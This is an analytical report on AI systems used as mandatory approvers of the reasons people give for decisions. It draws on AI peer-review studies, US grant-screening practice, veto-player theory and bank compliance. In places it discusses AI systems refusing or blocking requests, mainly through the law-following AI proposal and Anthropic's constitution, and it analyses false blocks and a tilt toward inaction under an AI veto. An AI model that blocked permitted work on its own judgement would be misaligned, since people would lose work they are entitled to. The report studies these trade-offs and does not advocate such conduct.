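# Requiring an AI system's approval of the reasons for human decisions: how it works and what can go wrong

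## What a justification gatekeeper is and why an institution might want one

A justification gatekeeper is an AI system that must approve the stated reasons for a proposal before people may act on it. Unlike a spending limit, which stops officials who lack the authority to act, a gatekeeper stops officials who have that authority until they justify using it in terms the system accepts. Organisations have long asked staff for written reasons, but in the 2020s large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became able to read those reasons and respond within minutes at very little cost. An institution can now require a reasoned case for decisions that were previously too small or too numerous for anyone to have time to review.

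Few institutions use the whole design, but parts of it are common in grant-making, scientific publishing and medical prior authorisation, where an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it.

### The steps of the design

The council of Eastmere, an invented city, bars its departments from paying out any grant above $50,000 without a certificate, which is the gatekeeper's recorded approval of the justification. The parks department wants to give $80,000 to a rowing club so that the club can stay open on summer evenings. An officer in the department, the proposer, writes a page arguing that vandalism along the river rises every July, that bored teenagers do most of it, and that a club open until ten would give them somewhere to go. The officer submits the page with a budget. A language model compares both with criteria that council staff wrote in advance, and returns either a certificate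 or a refusal with a list of objections. The finance office may pay once the certificate is on file; until then, the payment software rejects the transfer. After a refusal, the officer can drop the grant or rewrite the page and try again.

The certificate permits the grant but doesn't require it, so the department can still change its mind. Eastmere's system can err by refusing a certificate when the club would have cut the vandalism (a false block), or by issuing one because the officer's page reads well when the club exists only on paper (a false pass).

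### What a model can judge from the text alone

"Approving the reasons" can mean any of four checks, some much more demanding than others. The least demanding is completeness, which is whether the page names a recipient, a sum and a purpose. A model can check that from the text, and so could much simpler software. Next is validity, which is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The officer's argument needs an unstated premise, that the teenagers who break benches are the ones who would turn up to row, and a model can spot that gap from the text alone.

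A model working from text alone can't confirm that the premises are true. The officer states that vandalism rises in July, but checking this requires the police records. The model can compare the claim with the rest of the page and with general knowledge from its training, which will catch a contradiction or an absurdity but not a plausible falsehood about one riverbank. Whether the grant is wise also depends on things the officer never submitted, such as what $80,000 of street lighting would achieve, and on how much the council cares about teenagers compared with everyone else who uses the river.

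Scientific peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication, provides some evidence of how much these checks differ in practice. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe an AI reviewing system they built for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). To test it, they had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers, one error per copy, and counted how often the resulting review named the planted error. They compared the full system, which works through a paper in stages, with a single prompt asking for a review.

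| Where the planted error lay | Caught by a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (equations, proofs, algorithms) | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations (comparisons, data, statistics) | 52% | 75% |
| Story (the problem, and whether the evidence supports the main claim) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance (what is new compared with published work) | 26% | 45% |

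The ranking is roughly what the four checks would lead one to expect. Errors inside the argument were the easiest to catch, and errors about the paper's standing in the wider world were the hardest. Even this flatters a text-only gatekeeper, because the full system had tools: it could run code when checking correctness and evaluations, and search the web when checking significance. With the search tool it still missed more than half of the significance errors. (The stage devoted to significance caught 53%, and some of those findings then dropped out when the system compiled its final review.)

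The table also reports only how often the system caught errors, not how often it faulted a sound passage, which is the rate that determines a gatekeeper's false blocks. The underlying model was OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, and newer models presumably do better on every measure in the table. But a better model still has no access to Eastmere's police records unless somebody connects it to them.

### From advice to a hard veto

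Institutions can attach very different consequences to the same verdict. In the mildest arrangement, only the proposer sees it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a programme of this kind in January 2026 with a Google tool. ICML reports that about 4,500 papers received feedback before the submission deadline, typically within half an hour, and that only the authors could see it. The AAAI system's reviews also reached the people deciding on each paper, but they gave no scores or recommendations. In a 2026 experiment, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) randomly assigns reviewers to work unassisted or with a language model available, with either loose or structured guidance. In all three cases the AI only advises, and a person who disagrees can ignore it without telling anyone.

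Under a comply-or-explain rule, people may go against the system's verdict if they give written reasons. Some Chinese courts have asked this of judges who depart from a software recommendation. In Eastmere, the rule would let the head of parks pay the rowing club despite a refusal, by signing a reply to the model's objections. Writing a paragraph and putting one's name on record may be a small burden, but it falls only on people who disagree with the system.

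A hard veto removes that exit, so nothing proceeds without the certificate. A partial version operates in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *The Trump administration is holding up billions in HHS funding* (Katz and Winfield Cunningham, 2026) reports that every notice inviting applications for the department's grants must first clear an AI screen that flags words such as "culture", "gender" and "harm reduction". The notice then goes to an assistant secretary, the office of the health secretary and finally the White House budget office. The AI screen is compulsory and comes first, but it looks for words rather than assessing an argument, and officials make the later decisions. The reporters also describe long delays, including about 30 notices worth some $728 million at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They attribute those delays to the political review as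 a whole, so the figure does not measure the delay caused by the AI screen.

A gatekeeper's power depends on how people use it as well as on the formal rule. Its advice works like a veto if nobody dares to ignore it, and even a formal veto may stop very little if people can resubmit their reasons without limit.

### How a gate comes about

Some gates begin with a legal order. Executive Order 14222, which launched a cost-cutting drive by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led to a similar system in which humans, rather than an AI, approve the reasons. Under this system, called Defend the Spend, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires grant recipients to attach a detailed justification to every payment request, explaining why they are drawing the money and how they are using it, and NIH staff must review and approve it. A language model could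 replace the staff reviewers without any change to the form. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Orders Labor Agency to ‘Defend the Spend,’ Slowing Grants* (2025) describes a Labor Department version that asked for only one sentence per withdrawal. One sentence gives a reviewer, human or machine, hardly any argument to test, so the review becomes a check that the form is complete.

Other gates come from internal procedure. Katz and Winfield Cunningham describe a nine-step internal document in which the HHS word screen is the first step. Managers can introduce or withdraw such a step quickly. The same administration, for example, dropped a similar layer of grant review at its disaster-relief agency after members of both parties objected to slow aid. Outsiders may not know that an internal gate exists. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, note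 that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used language models to screen papers before review in 2026, and that conferences rarely disclose such automation.

A gate can also arise without anyone deciding to build one, when an institution relies on models for most of its drafting, analysis and record-keeping. If those models decline certain requests, anyone who wants the work done must put the request in a form the models will accept.

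*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents that serve their principals faithfully but refuse to break the law for them, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. The article argues that a leader who wants to seize power illegally now needs soldiers, police and clerks to go along, and some of them will refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution. It considers this reliance on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny. AI agents trained only to be loyal, which the article calls "AI henchmen", would remove that safeguard because they have no fear of losing a career or going to prison.

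O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter piece on the same proposal, suggest that Congress could enforce it by making funding conditional on an agency proving, by a specified test, that its agents follow the law before it deploys them. The gate, which would otherwise rest on the agency's dependence on its agents, would then be required by law.

The proposal leaves open, among other things, which laws the agents must follow and what they should do when the law is unclear. Both questions matter to anyone whose request is refused. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the research agenda, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). One objection concerns the word "design". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that systems produced by deep learning are not code in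 the ordinary sense and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to deterministic rules. If so, an official cannot look up in advance which requests the model will refuse, though they could with a statute or a conventional program.

The AI company Anthropic has already put a refusal of this kind in writing. Its 79-page "constitution", published in January 2026, sets out how its model Claude should behave and why. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes the document's central passage on power, which says Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and should do so even if the request comes from Anthropic. This legitimacy test covers more than the legality test in the law-following proposal, because a government can gather power through steps that are each lawful. It also requires more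 judgement from the model.

The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Abiri considers this a serious gap, because the company confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. When the Defense Department demanded use of Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On Abiri's account, those limits came from the contract, and the constitution played no part. The government then banned the company's products, but the military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. The episode did not involve a refusal by the model itself, but it shows how hard an embedded model can be to replace, which is what would give such a refusal its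 force.

A model that declines requests is only a partial gatekeeper, because it issues no certificate and nobody has to submit reasons to it. In practice it may become more like a full gatekeeper, since an official whose request it refuses will tend to ask again with an explanation, which then serves as a justification.

### The case for a gatekeeper

One reason an institution might want a justification gatekeeper is volume. People who must approve thousands of written reasons a day will either fall behind or stop reading. COGR, an association of US research universities, reports that recipients and agencies handled 107,497 payment justifications under Defend the Spend in 35 days, or roughly 3,000 a day. It says this took about 53,749 hours of redundant work. The transaction count is firmer than the hours, because COGR opposes the scheme and its total comes to exactly thirty minutes per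 transaction, which suggests that it assumed the rate rather than measured it.

Conferences face a similar problem. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's number, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. In less than a day, its AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for under a dollar each. AI is also helping to produce submissions. NeurIPS found that 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, or 28%, got the maximum score on a detector of AI-generated text. That score indicates heavy use of AI throughout a paper but doesn't prove that AI wrote every word. Once proposers can generate plausible reasons at almost no cost, a similarly cheap AI reader starts to look necessary.

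An institution might also want a gatekeeper to reduce corruption. Human reviewers have friends, rivals and careers that can influence their decisions. Under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers who collude can be removed from the system, have all their own papers rejected and be reported to their employers. A language model has no friends or relatives to favor. The Albanian government appealed to this advantage in 2025 when it announced that an AI system named Diella would take charge of public tenders. Some participants in the AAAI pilot who left written comments also valued the machine review as an impartial check on human variability and certain kinds of malicious conduct. The argument holds for the model, but not for the people who choose it and write its criteria.

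The best-documented argument concerns noise, the variation in verdicts that is unrelated to the merits of the case. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report measuring it as programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2021. They copied a random 10% of submissions and sent each original and its copy to separate committees that did not know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 (23.0%).

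The committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on an average of 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The two expert committees disagreed about a third less often than that. Still, 50.6% of the two committees' acceptances went to papers that the other committee rejected, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the list. The committees agreed even less on which papers to choose for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common.

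The finding seems robust. The same experiment in 2014, with 166 papers, gave 25.9%, and *The Review Lottery* (2026), which simulates pairs of committees from a statistical model of ICLR decisions, reproduces the 2021 figure under matched settings. The finding still calls for some caution. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy was doing better, which may have skewed the comparison. Many of the papers were also close calls. The disagreement falls to 16.0% if a bare acceptance and a rejection count as agreement where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way.

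How much of this inconsistency a gatekeeper would remove depends on its cause. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions, they found three kinds of case. In some, one committee had caught a wrong proof or a close precursor that the other had missed. A tireless machine reader should help with these. In others, the paper was borderline, and in the rest, experts disagreed about the value of the contribution. For borderline and contested papers, a single model applying one set of criteria would make the verdicts repeatable, which would be fairer across proposers, but it would do so by consistently favouring one view that may be no better founded than the alternative.

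The AAAI pilot gives the fullest picture of what participants thought of machine reviews in live use. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated human and AI reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54) and to research design (0.49), and overall thoroughness (0.48). On the other three criteria, respondents found AI reviews more prone to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly,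 which fits the low detection rate for significance. Authors' ratings of thoroughness varied less for AI reviews than for human ones, which hints at the consistency that advocates hope for.

The survey has obvious limits. Participation was voluntary, everyone knew which review the machine had written, and the team that ran the survey had also built the system, with computing credits donated by OpenAI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% said it had raised a concern that a human would have struggled to find. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

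That last figure matters most for a gatekeeper. The pilot's results are encouraging for AI advice, but it did not test whether a model's approval should be required, because the model never had to approve or reject anything. The results are less favourable where AI reviews include scores. Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found that the scores barely tracked those of human reviewers (a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but tracked each other more closely (0.49). In a larger set of 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, they measured how well each kind of score separated accepted papers from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human scores reached 0.82 and scores from AI-written reviews 0.71. This comparison favours the humans, since people made the final decisions and may have given more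 weight to human reviewers. Still, it does not support replacing the committee's decision with a model's score, and the agreement among AI reviewers may reflect shared habits rather than shared insight.

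## How a mandatory check changes which proposals pass

A gatekeeper with a hard veto can be added to the people who already approve proposals, so that a proposal needs approval from both. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied arrangements of this kind in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They assume that everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones, and they examine how an organisation's structure combines those errors. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy one approval is enough, as in a market where an inventor turned down by one investor can try another.

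Adding a reviewer to a hierarchy can only reduce the number of projects that go ahead, both good and bad, while adding one to a polyarchy has the opposite effect. The better structure for an organisation depends on whether it is harmed more by passing bad projects or by blocking good ones. Eastmere's hard veto creates a hierarchy of two, an official and a model, so the theory predicts fewer false passes and more false blocks than if officials decided alone.

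### Two approvals in series

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the official's errors and the model's are independent. Independence here means that, among good proposals, the official's approval of one tells you nothing about whether the model will approve it too, and likewise among bad ones. Then

P(pass) = p(human) × p(AI)

with one calculation for good proposals and another for bad ones. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the product is never larger than the smaller of the two.

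Suppose Eastmere's departments consider 1,000 large grants, of which 600 are good, meaning that someone who knew all the facts would fund them, and 400 are bad. Officials pass 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad. The model passes 90% and 20%. Officials working alone would approve 480 good grants and 120 bad ones. If both must approve, the pass rate for good grants is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, which gives 432, and for bad grants 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, which gives 24. Requiring the model's approval therefore blocks 96 bad grants but also 48 good ones, and the share of bad grants among those the city funds falls from 20% to about 5%.

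Each further check would do less, because each one leaves a smaller share of bad proposals for the next. Of the 144 grants that the officials approved and the model refused, two in three were bad. A third check as accurate as the model, with errors independent of both earlier checks, would refuse about 62 more, of which 19 would be bad and 43 good. A check that works well on the original proposals can therefore refuse mostly good ones when it comes after several others. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the cost of each evaluation to the trade-off and works out the best size for each structure.

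These predictions come from simple probability, and real organisations might not follow them, because reviewers talk to each other, defer to powerful colleagues and follow fashions. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports the first large test, on 609 mutual funds that made more than 150,000 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. Some funds required their managers to agree on what to buy, while others let each manager buy alone. Csaszar counted a purchase as an error if the stock then returned less than the average of the stocks the fund might have bought, and a failure to buy as an error if the stock did at least that well. As the theory predicts, consensus funds bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more opportunities. Funds that let managers buy alone bought roughly 70% more stocks per quarter than consensus funds, after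 adjusting for size, risk and investment style.

The funds are only an analogy for a mandatory check, and firms that are already cautious may choose to require consensus. The closest comparison to adding a check is between funds with a sole manager and funds run by a group that must agree, and it showed no clear difference in the number of purchases. The study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

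### What overlapping errors do to the gate

Much of the gate's value depends on the strong assumption that the model's errors are independent of the officials' errors. Suppose instead that the errors overlap as much as the pass rates allow. All 60 good grants that the model refuses are then among the 120 that the officials had already refused, so the gate blocks no additional good grants. All 80 bad grants that the model approves are among the 120 that the officials had approved. The result is 480 good grants and 80 bad ones, and the gate stops 40 bad grants instead of the 96 it would stop if the errors were independent.

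| Arrangement | Good grants that pass (of 600) | Bad grants that pass (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 480 | 120 |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 432 | 24 |
| Both must approve, full overlap | 480 | 80 |
| Both must approve, full overlap on good grants only | 480 | 24 |
| Both must approve, full overlap on bad grants only | 432 | 80 |
| Either approval is enough, independent errors | 588 | 176 |

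When the model tends to make the same mistakes as the officials, the check stops fewer bad grants, but it also blocks fewer good ones, because the officials would have rejected many of the proposals it wrongly refuses. Eastmere does worst if the model tends to miss the same bad grants as the officials but wrongly refuses different good ones, in which case the city loses 48 good grants to stop 40 bad ones.

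A gatekeeper that reads only the written justification could plausibly come close to that worst case. If the official and the model both rely on the officer's page, a false but believable claim about the riverbank will deceive both. An official who knows the river may accept a sound proposal that its author explains badly, but the model may still reject it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result in a formal model. When a person and an AI have largely the same information, the AI's help adds little, and people who treat the repeated evidence as new can make worse decisions with that help than without it.

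Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend Sah and Stiglitz's theory to errors whose correlation may differ between good and bad cases. They prove that when a panel must be unanimous, its false-pass rate rises steadily as its members' errors on bad cases become more correlated. If the members are equally accurate and their errors coincide almost perfectly, the panel performs like one judge. Because different language models share many of their errors, an institution that adds a second model to check the first should expect a smaller drop in false passes than multiplying the two models' false-pass rates suggests.

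The evidence on how far a person's errors overlap with a model's is somewhat more encouraging. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed six datasets in which people and machines had judged the same cases, ranging from skin cancer images and deepfake videos to geopolitical forecasts and the risk of rearrest. People and machines agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so their decisions were not independent. But in five of the six, people agreed with each other more than with the machine. A model may therefore add more as a second check than another official of equal accuracy would. None of the tasks involved judging someone else's written argument, where persuasive writing could sway both the person and the model.

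If officials see the model's verdict before they form their own view, they may adopt its errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual practice of giving people an AI recommendation first with having people and the AI judge separately and then combining their judgements. It concludes that separate judgement is better in almost all practical applications with trained decision-makers, because people struggle to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. Officials who know that a model will check their work may also stop checking it themselves, leaving only the model's check.

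### When bad proposals are rare

In the invented city of Eastmere, two grants in five are bad. Many institutions have far lower rates, and a check that works well in Eastmere can perform poorly there. Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposals are bad, and a check flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It flags 90 of the 100 bad proposals and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are right, because good proposals far outnumber bad ones.

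Under a hard veto, every flagged proposal is refused. If 1% of proposals are bad, a check that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones blocks five and a half good proposals for every bad one it stops. It would have to flag fewer than one good proposal in a hundred before even half of its flags were right. If 40% of proposals were bad, 92% of the same check's flags would be right. The buyer therefore most needs to know how common bad proposals are in its own files, and a vendor who quotes only the 90% and the 5% leaves that out. Banks that screen payments for money laundering face the same problem with false alarms.

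The check is worth keeping even though most of its flags are wrong. Staff can find most of the bad proposals by closely reading the 585 flagged ones, without reading the other 9,415. Problems arise when a flag alone is enough to block a proposal, because any given flag is probably wrong.

These counts also leave out the check's effect on which proposals people submit. Some people will not submit bad proposals once they know about the check. Others will drop good proposals because the money isn't worth the paperwork, and those losses won't be counted as false blocks.

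### The pull towards inaction

Eastmere's rule requires reasons from the officer who wants to fund the rowing club, but not from an official who would leave the riverbank as it is. Even if the AI system always judged the merits correctly, the rule would therefore bias the city toward inaction, because acting takes time and effort that doing nothing does not.

Political scientists have a theory of this tilt. George Tsebelis's 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, and predicts less change as the number of veto players grows. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) explains why with a map on which each player has a favourite policy. Players accept any policy closer to their favourite than the current one is, so the policies a player would accept fill a circle. Only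 policies inside every player's circle can pass. A new veto player adds a circle, so the area common to all of them can shrink, vanish or stay the same, but it can't grow.

Tsebelis gives the European Union as an example of the reverse process. Until the Single European Act of 1987, member governments in practice decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. The Act introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This fits the theory, but the governments signed the Act because they already wanted a single market, so the voting rule doesn't fully explain the result.

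In the same theory, an extra veto changes nothing if the new player's favourite policy lies between those of the existing players, because the new player will accept every change that they all accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Likewise, a gatekeeper whose criteria fall well within the range of its officials' views would block little that the officials would have passed, except by mistake. The analogy with legislatures weakens here, because Tsebelis's players block what they dislike, whereas a gatekeeper also blocks proposals that it wrongly judges to fail its criteria.

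A mandatory check favours whatever happens when no certificate is issued, so "status quo bias" is a slightly inaccurate name for its effect. Refusing a new grant preserves the status quo, but refusing a club that must reapply for a grant it has received for ten years brings an abrupt change. The payment reviews at the National Institutes of Health can also disrupt existing arrangements, since an unapproved request can cut off money for research already under way. An institution can change which outcome the check favours by choosing which acts need a certificate. Eastmere, for example, could require one for closing a boathouse as well as for funding it.

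When the check happens also matters. Political scientists use "gatekeeping" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the right of whoever moves first to preserve the status quo by keeping a matter from the others altogether. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) compares this right with an ordinary veto held by the same actor and finds gatekeeping inferior, because switching to the veto can leave some participants better off and none worse off. An intuitive reason is that someone who must decide at the start, and who distrusts what the others will do with a proposal, may withhold it even when they would have ended with a version acceptable to all, whereas someone with a veto can see that version before deciding. The paper also surveys governmental institutions and finds that formal gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent.

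The word screen at the US health department, which comes before any official's review, resembles the first-mover arrangement more than the veto. On Eastmere's figures, with independent errors, the order makes no difference to which grants pass, because 0.80 × 0.90 equals 0.90 × 0.80. It does change what officials see. If the model goes first, officials have only 620 proposals to read instead of 1,000, but they never see the other 380, so nobody can notice that 60 of those were good. If the officials go first, they must read everything, but the model then refuses only grants that some official wanted, and that official has a motive to contest the refusal.

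### Delay and outages

A mandatory check can change what an institution does even if it never permanently rejects a proposal. In *Limited Obstruction*, Fong and Krehbiel (2018) study a contest between a leader who can pass any bill and an opponent who can only make a bill take longer. In the simplest version, the leader has two units of time, and a bill takes one unit if the opponent lets it through and two if the opponent obstructs it. The opponent still gains considerable influence over which bills pass, because passing an obstructed bill leaves the leader no time to pass another.

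Suppose the head of parks has time to see two ordinary grants through before the budget year ends. The head's first choice is the rowing club, followed by a skate park and a footpath. If the model's objections mean the rowing club grant needs another round of evidence, that grant alone will use up the time for two. The head may then choose the skate park and the footpath, and no record will show a refusal. In Fong and Krehbiel's theory, the opponent chooses strategically which proposals to delay. A language model may have no such strategy, but the people who write its criteria might, and uneven delay would influence which grants the department makes even if nobody intended it.

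The model may answer within minutes, but gathering evidence, rewriting and resubmitting add to the delay. The harm this delay does varies greatly with the decision. If the rowing club wants money for the summer, a certificate in September is no more useful than a refusal. If the river floods on a Friday night and the city needs $60,000 for pumps, a few hours may matter more than the quality of the justification.

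An outage is the extreme case, because under a hard veto no answer counts as a refusal. Tsebelis describes the same effect in the European Parliament, where certain amendments need the support of a majority of all members, including absent ones. If half the members are absent, the rest must be unanimous. The Parliament's leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays and campaigning against absenteeism. A parliament can still function with some members missing, but when a city relies on one model for every certificate, an outage stops every department at once. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year.

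Eastmere could let payments through unchecked during an outage, which engineers call failing open. The city would get its pumps, but anyone with a weak proposal would have a reason to wait for an outage or cause one. Blocking all payments until the service returns, called failing closed, would remove that incentive but leave the city unable to pay for pumps while the river rises. Since neither setting suits every payment, the city would have to decide in advance which kinds of spending can't wait.

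### When the trade is worth making

Defenders of a gate can reply that some institutions act too readily. An official who announces a grant gets the credit at once, while any waste comes to light years later under somebody else. Tsebelis does not treat stability as a fault, and notes that people who like the current policy will like obstacles to changing it, and that many economists want governments to be able to commit to leaving the rules alone. The case for a gate is stronger still for powers such as demolishing a house or cutting off a family's benefits, where the people affected would gladly accept that officials sometimes fail to act.

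Blocking action in one place can also lead to action elsewhere. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to make policy themselves when a political system can't produce change. In Eastmere, departments might split large grants into several below $50,000. The gate would then reduce the number of certificates more than it reduced spending.

A gate is worth having if

(bad proposals it newly stops × cost of a false pass) > (good proposals it newly stops × cost of a false block) + cost of delay and of running it

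where "newly" restricts the count to proposals that would otherwise have gone ahead. With independent errors, Eastmere's gate stops 96 bad grants and 48 good ones. Leaving delay aside, it pays if a false pass costs more than half as much as a false block. If the errors overlap only on bad grants, the figures are 40 and 48, and a false pass must cost at least 1.2 times as much. Where 1% of proposals are bad and the check is the only one, the figures are 90 and 495, and the ratio rises to 5.5.

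Li and Hai multiply the odds that a proposal is bad by the harm of a false pass relative to that of a false block. The higher the result, the more approvals an institution should require. They tested the rule on panels drawn from 28 language models, which voted on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. Setting the required number of approvals according to the harm of each error, instead of defaulting to a majority, cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also allowing for correlated errors cut it to 50.77, so on these tasks, at least, accounting for the harm of each error helped more than accounting for how far the judges' errors overlapped.

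*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers the reverse arrangement, in which people approve the actions of AI agents. In its simplest case, an organisation should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. If errors build on earlier errors, it can be best to review only some. This rule has no term for wrong refusals. Applied to an AI reader that costs less than a dollar per document, it would seem to justify checking almost everything, even though wrong refusals and delay are then the main drawbacks of a veto.

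A false block does little harm if the proposer can resubmit next month with little loss, while a false pass does a lot of harm if nobody can reverse the action. A mandatory check therefore suits a demolition order, which can wait but can't be undone. It is a poor fit for emergency aid, because the people who needed the aid can't get the lost weeks back.

Even where a veto is better than no check, the same model might do more good in another role. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and a machine judge each case separately and that a second person decide when they disagree. On Eastmere's figures, if errors are independent, this would pass about 557 good grants and 70 bad ones, better on both counts than the officials alone. A second official would have to read 308 of the 1,000 proposals. The hard veto stops 46 more bad grants than the tie-breaker but loses 125 more good ones, so it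 is the better choice only if passing a bad grant does at least 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a good one. In all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, the tie-breaking rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, but the machine alone was more accurate still.

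## Precedents in automated compliance screening: banks and medical insurers

Banks and medical insurers ran mandatory checks for decades before language models existed. Their experience shows how fines, fees and staff shortages affect the balance between false blocks and false passes. Neither industry uses a full justification gatekeeper. Bank screening is an analogy, because the software examines payments and customers rather than arguments. Medical insurers' prior authorisation is a partial version, because a doctor must document why a patient needs a treatment and a reviewer must accept that case before the insurer commits to pay.

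### How a bank screens payments

Before a payment goes through, sanctions screening compares the names in it with government lists of people, companies and countries that the bank may not deal with. Since a name can have many spellings, the software looks for near matches and holds the payment until an analyst confirms the match or rules it out. A US bank can face a penalty for letting a forbidden payment through even if it didn't know, so it has good reason to set the software to flag even remote resemblances. The hold is a hard veto while it lasts. A customer can get it lifted by providing a passport or a date of birth, but arguing for the payment wouldn't help.

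Transaction monitoring checks payments for signs of money laundering, usually after they have gone through. Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on three days in a row. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime, so the monitoring software raises an alert. An analyst compares the deposits with the owner's history. If the café sells ice cream and the deposits were made in July, the analyst may close the alert with a written reason. Otherwise an investigator gathers more records and writes an account of who did what, when, and why it looks suspicious. The bank generally has 30 days from detecting the activity to send this account, called a suspicious activity report, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank is not allowed to tell the owner about the report.

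Few alerts lead to follow-up by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked what happened to their reports, a median of 4% of reports prompted follow-up from law enforcement. Together these figures suggest that about one alert in 600 led investigators to contact the bank. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that about 10% of the reports filed in Europe led to further investigation, a share that had not changed since 2006.

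Both figures are old. The American one probably understates how much the police use the reports, since they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The institute was also arguing for lighter rules. But laundering is rare among payments, so a high share of even a good detector's alarms will almost unavoidably be false.

### Defensive reporting

Banks can face large penalties for missing money laundering. TD Bank, for example, agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 over failures in its monitoring. But a bank isn't fined for reporting an innocent customer, and US law shields it from lawsuits over the report. Banks therefore file many reports to avoid blame rather than because they suspect a crime, which is known as defensive reporting.

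In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts worked out how fines for missed cases affect what banks report. A bank that cares only about its own costs will file a report whenever the chance of a fine, multiplied by the size of the fine, exceeds the cost of filing. If a report costs $200 to prepare and the fine is $1 million, the bank should report any payment with more than a 1-in-5,000 chance of bringing the fine. If the fine rises to $10 million, the threshold drops to 1 in 50,000. The authorities then receive more reports but learn less from each, and they would learn nothing from a bank that reported every payment. Takáts recommends smaller fines and a fee for each report to discourage false alarms.

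The same fear affects what analysts write. The most likely reader of a note closing an alert is a bank examiner who opens the file a year later. The examiner can easily check that the note exists and covers the expected points, but would struggle to check whether the analyst was right about the café. Analysts therefore have a reason to write long, uniform notes on cases that needed only one sentence.

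In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators tried to cut this work. They said in joint guidance that banks need not document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually do if they do document it. They also said that deposits near the $10,000 line do not by themselves require a report, which would spare the café owner unless the bank had another reason for suspicion. The guidance reduces the documentation examiners expect, but the fine for a missed case is unchanged.

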